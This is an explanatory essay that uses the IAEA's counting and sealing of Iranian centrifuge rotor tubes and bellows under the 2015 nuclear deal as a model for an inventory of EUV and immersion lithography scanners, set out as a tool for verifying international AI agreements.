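# Monitoring of Centrifuge Rotors and Bellows under the Iran Nuclear Deal as a Precedent for Counting Lithography Tools

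## Centrifuges, lithography scanners and the idea of counting equipment

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, of 14 July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and foreign powers agreed to lift sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union's High Representative for foreign affairs. On 20 July, the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231 (2015)* and asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, to verify that Iran kept its commitments.

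Most of those commitments covered how much uranium Iran could hold, how far it could enrich it, and where, but a smaller group covered machinery. For 20 years the IAEA could use seals, cameras and similar devices to monitor rotors and bellows, two parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and Iran had to supply an inventory of all its rotors and bellows. A new rotor contains no uranium, so inspectors were counting equipment, with the uranium accounts as a second check.

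A state might also have to declare its lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, but no controlled material passes through them for inspectors to weigh. Some proposed agreements on artificial intelligence would depend on knowing who can make advanced chips, so it matters how well counting equipment works when there is nothing else to count.

The IAEA began verifying the deal on 16 January 2016, and all parties remained in it until President Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. Iran began to drop its commitments in stages on 8 May 2019, and the monitoring of rotors and bellows ended in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), verification and monitoring cost an estimated €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million comes from contributions outside the regular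 budget. That sum covers every commitment in the deal as well as Iran's Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access than a standard safeguards agreement.

The resolution contains a clause that its provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other State", and the agreement has a nearly identical one. No government can therefore argue that Iran's acceptance binds anybody else, but anyone can still draw on the practical experience of numbering, sealing and filming equipment.

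### How a gas centrifuge works

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, a lighter isotope (a variant of the same element) whose nuclei split readily enough to run a reactor or a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Reactor fuel needs 3 to 5 per cent and weapons about 90 per cent, according to Iran Watch's explainer *Iran's Centrifuges* (2023).

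A gas centrifuge is a thin-walled cylinder, the rotor, that spins inside an airless casing. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride gas. The spin presses the gas towards the wall, and the molecules that carry uranium-238 slightly more than the others, which leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. At equilibrium the gain between wall and axis is

α = exp(ΔM v² / 2RT),

where ΔM is the difference in mass between the two kinds of molecule (0.003 kilograms per mole), v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. With the wall moving at 400 metres a second and the gas at 300 kelvin, α comes to about 1.10: the ratio of light to heavy uranium is 10 per cent higher at the axis than at the wall. At 500 metres a second the gain is about 16 per cent. A slow circulation of gas up and down the rotor repeats the separation along its length, so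 a taller rotor separates more.

Speed and height both make the rotor harder to build. A fast rotor needs a material that is strong for its weight, such as high-strength aluminium, maraging steel (a very strong alloy) or carbon fibre. A tall rotor bends violently at certain speeds and has to pass through some of them to reach its working speed. Designers therefore build it from several short tubes joined by bellows, thin flexible rings that let the rotor bend without breaking. The IR-1, Iran's basic machine, has four aluminium tubes with three maraging steel bellows between them.

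Engineers state a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU) a year, which measure the effort of separating the two isotopes. Iran first claimed 2 to 3 SWU for the IR-1, but it delivers about 0.8. Iran Watch puts the later IR-2m and IR-4 at 4 to 5, while Iran claims 10 for the IR-6. One machine achieves little separation, so plants connect them in cascades, in which each stage feeds the next. Iran's first production cascade, in 2006, had 164 centrifuges.

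Better centrifuges make a secret enrichment plant easier to hide. Iran Watch estimates that IR-2m centrifuges in a hall twice the size of a hockey rink's ice could turn natural uranium into enough material for one weapon in as little as four months. IR-6 machines in the same hall could do it in two and a half months. Satellites and informants may miss a building of that size. But anyone filling it would still need rotors, and if inspectors had a complete list of Iran's rotors, they would find some missing.

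### What a scanner does

Chip factories build circuits in layers. For each layer, workers coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. A scanner then shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and projects a reduced image of it onto the wafer. In *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, VerWey (2024) compares the process to developing a photograph and says the factory repeats it dozens of times before the pattern is complete.

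The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The usual rule is

CD = k₁ λ / NA,

where CD is the smallest feature a single exposure can print, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process and in practice falls to about 0.3.

Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres and put a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35. The rule then gives features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard models have an NA of 0.33, which gives features of about 12 nanometres.

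Light with such a short wavelength is hard to make and steer. The EUV machine produces it by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin with lasers every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of these machines. VerWey reports that one cost $350 million as of 2023, roughly thirty times what the IAEA spends in a year on all its work under the Iran deal.

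A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by printing one dense layer in several passes through an immersion scanner, though this takes longer and causes more defects. Chinese factories rely on this method because the Netherlands blocks sales of EUV machines to them on national security grounds. Counting only EUV scanners would therefore miss some of a country's capacity to make advanced chips, while including immersion scanners would mean tracking many more machines.

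EUV scanners are easier to count than centrifuge rotors because they are much larger. One person can carry a rotor tube, and Iran's workshops made them by the thousand. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers on 20 lorries and three cargo planes. But ASML reportedly makes only about 15 per cent of the machine itself and assembles it from 100,000 parts that 5,000 suppliers provide. Rules for counting scanners therefore have to specify when a set of crated parts counts as one.

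### Four terms from nuclear inspection

The terms for checking what a state has declared come from nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's inspection system, and the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines most of them.

Material accountancy means establishing how much of a substance is present in a defined area and how that amount changes over time. Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships out 480. Its books should show 1,020, but the operators weigh what they have and find 1,019. Inspectors call the missing kilogram "material unaccounted for" and compare it with the measurement uncertainty. Measurement error could explain the gap if that uncertainty is 2 kilograms, but the gap needs another explanation if the uncertainty is only 200 grams.

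Item accountancy applies where controlled items stay whole, as fuel does at most reactors. Inspectors count the items, confirm the identity of each and check that nobody has altered it. If a storage pond should hold 212 fuel assemblies with listed serial numbers and an inspector finds 211, the inspector can identify the missing one. Weighing errors do not affect this method, but a dummy with the right serial number could pass a simple count. The IAEA therefore also measures the nuclear material inside such items without opening them. That check cannot be used on scanners or unused rotor tubes, because they contain no nuclear material.

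Inspectors use containment and surveillance to monitor equipment between inspections. Containment is a physical barrier that stops people from reaching or moving an item unnoticed, and surveillance is observation by an inspector or a recording device. For example, an inspector might count forty spare rotor tubes into a steel cage, close the door with an electronic seal that logs every opening, and point a camera at the door.

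Those devices preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken chain of evidence that an earlier count still holds. If the inspector returns after three months and finds no opening in the seal's log and no gap in the film, the count of forty still stands and the cage can stay shut. If the camera lost power for a week and the seal is broken, the count shows only how many items the cage held on the day of the count.

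The remedy for such a break differs between material and equipment. With nuclear material, the IAEA treats seals and cameras as a complement to accountancy. A broken seal does not prove that anything is gone, and the "ultimate resolution" is to verify the material itself. With equipment, inspectors can open the cage and recount the forty tubes, but that does not tell them whether a workshop made fifty more while no camera was running. In Iran, the extra centrifuges would at least have needed uranium, and its removal might have shown up in the uranium accounts. An undeclared scanner needs wafers, chemicals and electricity, and nobody keeps international accounts of those.

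### What inspectors could see before 2015

Standard safeguards follow nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all uranium, plutonium and thorium in their peaceful nuclear activities. A workshop that shapes aluminium into rotor tubes holds no nuclear material, so the IAEA does not routinely inspect it under a standard agreement.

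The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), the template for every later Additional Protocol, narrowed this gap by requiring states that adopt it to report certain activities even if they involve no nuclear material. The annex that names these activities, the *List of Activities Referred to in Article 2.a.(iv) of the Protocol* (1998), begins with "the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes or the assembly of gas centrifuges", an entry that does not include bellows.

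The declaration also requires little detail. Under the IAEA's protocol with Liechtenstein, which follows the standard wording, the state must describe the "scale of operations" at each such location. A government could do that by reporting that a workshop makes several hundred tubes a year. It does not have to number the tubes, say how many exist or report where each one went. Inspectors may visit to resolve a question about the declaration, but they have no list to check the stock against.

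Even this did not apply in Iran for most of the decade before the deal. Iran carried out its protocol voluntarily for a time and stopped in 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*. Inspectors regained access to the workshops under the interim deal, the *Joint Plan of Action* (November 2013), which allowed "managed access" to centrifuge assembly workshops and to rotor production workshops and storage facilities. Managed access means visits under agreed conditions that let the host protect sensitive details.

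The IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards led this access during a trip from 3 to 7 February 2014 (IAEA, 2014), and a later IAEA report that year confirmed that it had continued (IAEA, 2014). Iran and the IAEA also included it in a separate list of measures due by 25 August 2014. An experienced inspector can learn from such visits roughly how fast a workshop is producing, but not how many rotors it has already made.

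The 2015 deal closed that gap with its inventory, but inspectors had counted equipment before. After the Gulf War of 1991 the Security Council placed Iraq under long-term monitoring, which the IAEA ran for nuclear matters and a United Nations Special Commission ran for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Their inspectors listed dual-use equipment, meaning machinery with both civilian and military uses, tagged items and installed cameras. The work stopped in December 1998, when the inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes. In October 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that satellite images showed entire buildings had been dismantled. The buildings had housed precision machines tagged by the agency, including flow-forming machines, which can make rotor tubes. Iran negotiated the terms of its monitoring, whereas Iraq had submitted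 after a defeat. The Iranian inventory was also narrower and more complete, because it covered every example of two specialised parts, while the Iraqi lists covered many kinds of general-purpose machinery.

### Why anyone would count scanners

Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, and VerWey notes that all of today's most advanced AI chips contain semiconductors made with EUV lithography. Enforcing a treaty that limited large training runs would require knowing where such chips are. A register would cover only declared chips, so a factory outside it could keep adding to a hidden stock, but only if it had scanners. A count of scanners would therefore limit how many chips a country could make in secret, much as a count of rotors limits the size of a secret enrichment plant.

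There are two objections to focusing on scanners. A scanner count doesn't cover existing chips, which may be enough for a violation, and chip makers closely guard the layout and performance of their production lines. Most published schemes for verifying AI agreements start from the chips instead. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of the models they train, for inspectors to examine later, and that governments watch the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, drew on the record of nuclear inspections and concluded that the problems for AI could be reduced to a manageable level if states prepared early, above all by developing ways to check hardware without exposing secrets.

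Of these proposals for verifying AI agreements, *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) deals most directly with chip factories. It lists ten methods, including inspection of semiconductor manufacturing plants, which it classes among those that need the inspected state's consent, as inspections of rotor workshops did in Iran. RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that rely on features of the chips, devices attached to them and information from people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is mainly about rules for developing and deploying large AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours halting the race towards superhuman AI, published a draft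 treaty in 2025 that would track AI chips and check what their owners do with them.

None of these works makes counting scanners one of its main proposals. Wasil and colleagues would send inspectors into chip factories, but these visits would resemble the managed access of 2014 more than the inventory of 2015. Item accountancy for scanners would require an identity and a declared location for each machine, and rules for when its owner sells it, scraps it or strips it for parts.

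## The inventory: numbering rotors and bellows, and numbering scanners

Iran accepted a record of this kind for its centrifuge parts. The rules are in paragraphs 79 and 80.1 of the deal's first annex, which the UN Security Council attached to its resolution. In paragraph 79, Iran and the IAEA agreed to apply containment and surveillance to rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years. In paragraph 80.1, Iran agreed to give an initial inventory of every existing tube and bellows and then report changes. Inspectors could verify the inventory "by item counting and numbering" and with seals and cameras. They could check loose parts and those "in all existing and newly produced centrifuges."

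### How the inventory worked

The initial inventory established the opening stock, which inspectors could not have learned from the workshop visits of 2014. It also included the parts inside finished machines. If the list had covered only loose parts, a workshop could have removed 400 tubes from it by reporting that it had built 100 IR-1 centrifuges, and inspectors would have had no right to check whether the tubes were really inside. Under paragraph 80.1, a tube stayed on the list when workers joined it into a rotor, put the rotor into a casing, and sent the finished machine to a cascade hall or a store.

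Numbering a rotor tube inside a casing is awkward because the casing is closed and under vacuum, and the rotor may be spinning. The deal's text does not specify a method. For new machines, inspectors could record the part numbers during assembly, then number and seal the casing, so that one intact seal on an IR-1 accounts for its four rotor tubes and three bellows. For machines that Iran built before the deal, they would have to open the casings or assume that each closed IR-1 contains those seven parts.

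Marking is also a problem because a deep engraving could weaken or unbalance a thin wall that moves at hundreds of metres a second. The mark therefore has to be light, and light marks are easier to copy. Measuring the length, diameter and wall thickness of a few tubes at each visit would make it harder to pass off a dummy.

An inventory also needs definitions. In paragraph 54 the parties promised to agree, before the deal took effect, on a template for describing eight types of centrifuge. They did not write down how often Iran had to report changes to the inventory, which matters when a workshop can make tubes every day.

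The rotor inventory's 20-year term was longer than that of most limits in the deal. For 15 years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and could enrich only at Natanz. Counted from January 2016, both limits would have lapsed in 2031 and the rotor inventory in 2036. In the five years between, Iran could have stockpiled more enriched uranium and enriched at other sites, but the IAEA would still have had a list of its rotors. The IAEA would also still have been monitoring Iran's uranium ore concentrate, under a 25-year commitment, so the second check on the equipment count would have weakened after 2031 but not disappeared.

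The IAEA does not seem to have ever published a count of tubes or bellows. In its quarterly reports during the monitoring, it confirmed that Iran had declared its production and stock of both parts and had let inspectors verify them, but it gave no totals. The deal let Iran keep 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges running at Natanz, which contain 20,240 tubes and 15,180 bellows. The inventory must therefore have covered more than 35,000 parts, not counting spares, stored machines and newer models.

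### Why tubes and bellows

Negotiators could have chosen other parts, such as magnets, bearings or the frequency converters that control the motors. In 2011, a United Nations panel listed "choke point" items that Iran needed for centrifuges and could not then produce, including high-strength materials, electrical controls and vacuum equipment. Voûte and Lincy (2021), who describe the list in *Beyond the IR-1*, think these items probably no longer hold Iran back, because its own industry has improved.

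An inventory depends on every machine containing the part and on the part having little other use, so that inspectors do not have to follow thousands of legitimate customers. It can work even if the state is able to make the part itself. Frequency converters and vacuum pumps do not meet the second condition, since ordinary factories use them. Rotor tubes meet both, and no centrifuge can be built without one. The negotiators also treated the rotor as the essential part when they limited centrifuge production. From the end of the eighth year Iran could make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, but only "without rotors", and it could make complete ones only after the tenth year.

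Bellows are hard to make, but they are less suitable for counting than rotor tubes because a short centrifuge can work without them. Voûte and Lincy describe two experimental Iranian models, the IR-2 and IR-3, that have a single carbon-fibre tube and run below the speeds at which a long rotor bends. These machines separate less uranium, but a state could build many of them to evade a count of bellows alone, so inspectors have to rely mainly on counting tubes.

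The parts differ by model:

| Centrifuge | Rotor tubes | Bellows |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Four, aluminium, 10.5 cm wide and 40 cm long | Three, maraging steel |
| IR-2m | Two, carbon fibre, 17 cm wide and about 60 cm long | One, maraging steel |
| IR-4 | Two, carbon fibre, same size as the IR-2m's | One, carbon fibre |
| IR-6 | Probably two, carbon fibre | Probably one, metal in at least some machines |
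| IR-6s | One, probably carbon fibre | None |
| IR-8 | Number unknown, probably carbon fibre | Number unknown |

The dimensions of the IR-1 fit the usual description of four tubes and three bellows. Its rotor assembly is about 180 centimetres long, and four 40-centimetre tubes take up 160, which leaves 20 for the bellows and end pieces. Five tubes would be too long. The IR-6 shows why inspectors need to see the parts. Iran claimed that its whole rotor assembly was carbon fibre, but according to Iran Watch, the IAEA verified in January 2021 that Iran had made metal bellows for it.

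### The stock balance and the ceiling on machines

For each part, the record has to satisfy a simple sum at every inspection:

closing stock = opening stock + made − destroyed − exported.

Suppose Iran starts a quarter with 4,000 IR-1 tubes, makes 300, loses 120 in crashes and exports none. The closing stock should be 4,180, and a difference of even one tube needs an explanation. If inspectors find 4,172, eight tubes are missing, and they can identify which eight from the list of numbers. If they find 4,190, somebody has made at least ten tubes without declaring them.

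The sum is only as reliable as the evidence for each term. Monitoring of the workshops supports the figure for tubes made, and exports leave records in two countries. The evidence for destruction is weakest, because a rotor that fails at full speed may break into fragments and the piece with the number on it may be unreadable. If inspectors accepted scrap as proof that four tubes had been destroyed, Iran could keep the tubes and hand over other aluminium. To guard against this, inspectors could weigh the scrap and test the alloy, a crude form of material accountancy.

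The stock of parts sets a ceiling on the number of machines. If a centrifuge needs t tubes and b bellows, then T tubes and B bellows allow at most

M = min(T/t, B/b)

machines. For the IR-1, 4,000 tubes would be enough for 1,000 machines and 2,700 bellows for only 900, so the ceiling is 900. It covers every declared machine, including those already spinning, because their parts are on the list too.

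The 400 tubes left over in this example deserve an inspector's attention. A state that wanted 100 secret centrifuges would normally have to hide 400 tubes and 300 bellows. With this surplus, it would have to hide only the bellows, which it could match with declared tubes taken from the store when it was ready to leave the agreement. Keeping the two stocks in proportion makes cheating harder.

The ceiling also depends on which machines the parts fit. According to Voûte and Lincy, the IR-2m and the IR-4 differ visibly only in the material of their bellows, so the same tubes may serve both. With 1,000 such tubes, 300 steel bellows and 400 carbon-fibre bellows, Iran could build up to 300 IR-2m or up to 400 IR-4 machines, but no more than 500 altogether. It could instead build 1,000 short centrifuges with one tube each, but each would have a lower output. The total amount of rotor is therefore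 more certain than the number of machines, and it is more closely related to enrichment capacity.

Outsiders can also estimate the number of parts from the number of installed centrifuges. Iran Watch listed 7,260 IR-1, 7,060 IR-2m, 4,321 IR-4 and 3,256 IR-6 centrifuges installed on the eve of the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Based on the parts per machine in the table above, they would contain about 58,000 tubes and 36,000 bellows. But Iran Watch had to estimate many of its figures by multiplying the number of cascades by an average of 166 or 174 machines, and it warns that its table is not an inventory of all centrifuges in Iran. Iran Watch's table omits spare rotors and machines in storage, which an inventory of parts would have included.

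### The same record for scanners

A scanner record would be far shorter. ASML has made about 340 EUV scanners in its history, about one for every hundred parts in the IR-1 machines at Natanz. The balance needs one more term for any country that buys its machines abroad:

closing stock = opening stock + made + imported − scrapped − exported.

Most countries make no scanners, so their "made" term is zero, and inspectors can check the import term against another party's records. Iran declared its own rotors, and nobody outside Iran had sold them or kept a list of them. For EUV scanners, inspectors can compare the maker's complete list of deliveries line by line with the chip company's list of the scanners it runs, and export licences provide a third list.

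| What the entry holds | Who declares it | How a visit confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and exact model | Maker on delivery, owner every year | Inspector reads the plate on the frame and compares it with the maker's list |
| Serial numbers of the optics, light source and wafer stages | Maker's service engineers | Inspector checks the plates on a random sample of modules |
| Factory, building and position on the floor | Owner | Inspector finds the machine from a simple plan |
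| Status: in crates, under installation, running, idle or retired | Owner | Inspector looks at the power, vacuum and gas connections and may ask for a test exposure |
| Upgrades since delivery | Maker | Inspector compares the maker's service log with the machine's settings |
| Sale or move | Seller and buyer separately | Inspector matches the two reports and visits the new site |

Inspectors would have to worry less about scanners moving between visits than about rotor tubes. A state could show a crate of tubes in one town on Monday and the same crate in another on Thursday, so inspectors have to number every tube or stop all movement during the count. A scanner could not be moved that quickly. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, a survey by the technology news site Tom's Hardware, cites Intel's figure of 150 tonnes for the EXE:5200B, one of ASML's newest EUV machines.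 It arrives in 250 crates, and 250 engineers need six months to assemble it on site. Inspectors could therefore spread their visits over months.

Chip makers would object to the visits more than to the list, because an inspector could learn more from the machines around the scanner than from the scanner itself. The JCPOA addressed a similar worry by requiring the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. In a chip factory, the owner could cover the neighbouring equipment and lead the inspector to one plate at a time, since the check requires no information about the wafers. The scanner's position on the floor is the most sensitive item in the table, and a building and bay number might be enough.

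### Which module carries the identity

A rotor tube is a single piece that is lost when it breaks, but engineers take a scanner apart to replace and upgrade its parts throughout its life. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025 from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold, according to Tom's Hardware. Its NXE:3800E, a current EUV model, prints 195 wafers an hour as delivered and 230 after an upgrade, so two inventory entries with the same model name can differ in output by 18 per cent. The lower part of that model, which contains the wafer handler and stage mechanics, is the same as in the EXE series, a newer line with larger optics, so a spare lower module in a warehouse could belong to either.

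Suppose a register identifies each scanner by the plate on its frame. Over three years, a factory replaces the optics, light source and stages of one old machine, then builds the removed parts into a second frame elsewhere. The register still shows one machine, although two now exist, and an inspector who checked the plate every year would find nothing wrong.

The deal with Iran offers a model for identifying scanners. Inspectors counted rotors, which do the separating and are hard to make, and ignored casings. In a scanner, the closest equivalent to the rotor is the projection optics, the lenses or mirrors that form the image. The optics determine the numerical aperture and therefore the finest pattern the machine can print, and factories replace them far less often than the worn parts of the light source. A register could identify each scanner by its optics and record the frame only as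 their location. Each time an engineer exchanged a numbered module, the register would list the old one separately as a spare, as scrap or as returned to the maker.

The ceiling from the centrifuge example then applies to scanners as well. If a country has received 41 sets of optics, 46 light sources and 44 lower modules, it can run at most 41 scanners, however many frames it has. Numbering three or four modules per machine would be enough to set this limit, without tracking the rest of the machine's roughly 100,000 parts.

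It is unclear how likely anyone is to build a second scanner from parts. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report* calls it impossible, given the machine's complexity. That may be true of a scanner that prints chips commercially, but it is less certain for immersion machines, which are simpler and much more common. Upgrades are the more immediate problem. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue in *The Lithography Loophole* that the United States and its allies should urgently restrict China's ability to upgrade its older machines as well as to buy more. Export rules already forbid ASML to raise the output of scanners in China by more than 1 per cent or to improve their overlay, the accuracy with which each layer lines up with the one below. A register would need to record upgrades to show whether anyone had kept to that rule.

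### The dispute over an EUV scanner in China, 2026

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV scanner to SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. After American pressure it did not renew the licence in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine, as Reuters reported in January 2020. In the spring of 2026 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned an EUV scanner might have reached China anyway. Bloomberg first reported this in June. On 19 June Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported for Reuters, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, that ASML said it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for one.

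ASML had already tried to settle the matter with a count. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that, after a meeting with Lutnick in April, the company circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". It listed 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that their owners had decommissioned, none of them in China. ASML also argued that a machine could not disappear, because the company can automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or loss of connection across the fleet, and because customers cannot remove or relocate a machine without ASML's help.

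The American side did not accept this. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they believed ASML was not acting in good faith. They said they had evidence that the company had sent Chinese customers special transport equipment and other components for use with EUV machines. They refused to show the evidence, citing its sensitivity, and did not claim to have proof that a complete EUV machine was running in China. According to Jacobs, they also declined to explain why they had brought no public enforcement action if they suspected a violation.

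The Dutch government sided mostly with the company. Its foreign ministry said it enforced the export rules very strictly. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told *The Economist* on 2 July that his government was not investigating the American claim, but would if there were anything to investigate. news.at's *Hat China die wichtigste Maschine der Welt ergattert?*, a German version of the magazine's article, adds that ASML had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none. Some people familiar with the matter called the claim "unconfirmed" but not baseless. Many industry experts thought it very unlikely that a complete machine had reached China, but some thought components had.

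One claim is that a complete ASML scanner is in China, and another is that ASML sent parts or transport equipment that belong to EUV machines. ASML's figure of 340 bears only on the first claim. Reuters had also reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. Somebody who heard of an "EUV machine in China" might have heard of that one, though neither side was arguing about this possibility directly.

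The figure roughly fits ASML's sales. The company reported selling 18 EUV systems in 2018, 26 in 2019, 31 in 2020, 42 in 2021, 40 in 2022, 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024, for a total of 254. Tom's Hardware gives 48 for 2025 and 16 for the first quarter of 2026, which brings the total to 318. That leaves 22 for the years before 2018, which is about right, since ASML was then delivering its first pre-production machines and later selling small numbers. The sum cannot be exact, because ASML counts a sale when it books the revenue, which may be some time after the machine leaves the factory. It is also unclear when the document's count ended and whether it included every early test machine. The sales figures could be off by perhaps ten machines either way, so they cannot settle a dispute about one machine.

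Agreement between the two numbers is also weak evidence because both come from ASML. The sales figures are firmer, because outside auditors examine the company's accounts and customers paid for the machines. No outsider has published a check of the machines' locations. ASML has a stake in the answer, since it expects China to bring in about a fifth of its revenue in 2026 and Congress was considering a bill that would cut off much of that trade. The officials had a stake too, because they were pressing for tighter controls, and keeping their evidence secret made their claim easier to make.

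An independent count could have settled the claim about a complete scanner. ASML would have given inspectors the serial number and address of all 340 machines in confidence, and the inspectors would have visited each one. If they had found every machine, no finished ASML scanner could have been in China, unless ASML had built one off its books. If one had been missing, both sides would have known which machine it was, who last owned it and when ASML last had contact with it. The American officials would not have had to reveal their evidence, and ASML would not have had to publish where its customers keep their machines.

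The inspectors would have needed to see nearly all of them. If one machine out of 340 is missing and inspectors choose which to visit at random, the chance that they pick the missing one is the number of visits divided by 340. To reach 95 per cent they would have to make 323 visits. Rotor tubes are more forgiving, because a useful theft involves many of them. Suppose 400 of the 20,240 tubes at Natanz, enough for 100 IR-1 centrifuges, are gone. Inspectors who ask to see 150 tubes at random then have about a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one that is not there:

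1 − (1 − 400/20,240)^150 ≈ 0.95.

A full count of scanners is still practical, since a few large companies own nearly all of them. The 26 decommissioned machines would take the most work, because their owners may have stored them, sold them or stripped them for parts.

The same visits would have done little to resolve the claim about components, because ASML's assurance that none of its machines is in China could be true even if a container of EUV parts sat in a Chinese warehouse. To check for such parts, inspectors would need the register of modules, with an entry for every spare set of optics and every light source that ASML had shipped, and probably a list of transport frames. The record also needs separate fields for owner and place, since the EUV scanner that SMIC bought is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware.

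### How many immersion scanners there are

For immersion DUV machines, there is no figure comparable to ASML's 340. ASML sold 129 of them in 2024, 131 in 2025 and 17 in the first quarter of 2026. That total of 277 in little more than two years is close to the number of EUV scanners now in use. The company has sold immersion scanners for about two decades, so the world's stock is probably well over a thousand.

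The best public estimate for China comes from the Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank that favours a complete ban on selling immersion scanners to China. In a September 2026 report, its researchers estimated that Chinese-owned factories imported 343 ASML immersion scanners between 2012 and early 2026. Of these, 270 were a type they call the NXT:1980i, 28 were more advanced and about 45 were older. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, the total seems plausible, but nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's published accounts. The researchers estimated that China bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, roughly 70 per cent and 68 per cent of ASML's immersion scanner sales in those years.

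The figure of 343 counts only imports, not the current stock. According to Lianhe Zaobao's Chinese-language account of the report, *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, the researchers did not subtract machines that owners had retired or re-exported. They also left out imports by foreign-owned factories in China. An inventory would have to include those machines, just as Iran's covered every rotor in the country, regardless of who held it. The count may also miss second-hand machines, since Tom's Hardware says that one version of the NXT:1980i is readily available used.

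Other estimates are less precise. Fedasiuk and Torres write of "several hundred" DUV machines, a category that also includes the older dry type. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous @lithos_graphein (2026), cites an estimate of 350 advanced scanners in operation. That is more than the think tank's total for imports since 2012, even though some of the older machines have presumably stopped working. The higher figure may include scanners in foreign-owned factories, or it may just be a round number.

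Even the model names are uncertain. ASML has never made a scanner called the NXT:1980i, and Tom's Hardware says the label probably combines the NXT:1980Di with the faster NXT:1980Fi. The two news accounts also differ on the 28 advanced machines. Tom's Hardware lists 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i, while Lianhe Zaobao lists the NXT:2050i and the NXT:2100i. ASML has a serial number for every machine it delivered, and a list of them would quickly clear up this confusion.

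If China ever declared its immersion scanners, the estimate would give inspectors a starting point. If it declared 300, inspectors would cross those off ASML's delivery list and ask what had happened to each remaining machine. China might show scrapped frames for some and export papers for others. Inspectors would also have to track machines inside the country, because owners can move them. The think tank's researchers warn that a company could transfer a whole scanner, or its key parts, from a factory that makes simple chips to one under export restrictions.

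ASML knows where its immersion scanners are partly because its engineers visit to repair them. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban the sale of immersion scanners to China, and @lithos_graphein reports that the Senate version would also stop the servicing of those already there. That would make the scanners in China harder to keep running, but it would also end the visits, and after a few years ASML's list of their locations would be out of date.

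That list would never include scanners made in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that China has begun making immersion scanners at low volume, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. Reuters named the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023. No foreign seller or customs office has a record of these machines, so inspectors could learn of them only from a Chinese declaration or by watching the factory that builds them.

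## Surveillance of the machines and workshops that make the equipment

Iran agreed to declare the workshops that made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, and to let the IAEA monitor them. In paragraph 61 of the annex to the UN Security Council's resolution, Iran undertook to make centrifuges and their components only for the enrichment and research that the annex allowed. Inspectors cannot check that limit on purpose by counting parts. In paragraph 80.2, Iran promised to declare "all locations and equipment, namely flow-forming machines, filament-winding machines and mandrels" that it used to make rotor tubes or bellows, and accepted continuous monitoring of that equipment for the same 20 years as the inventory.

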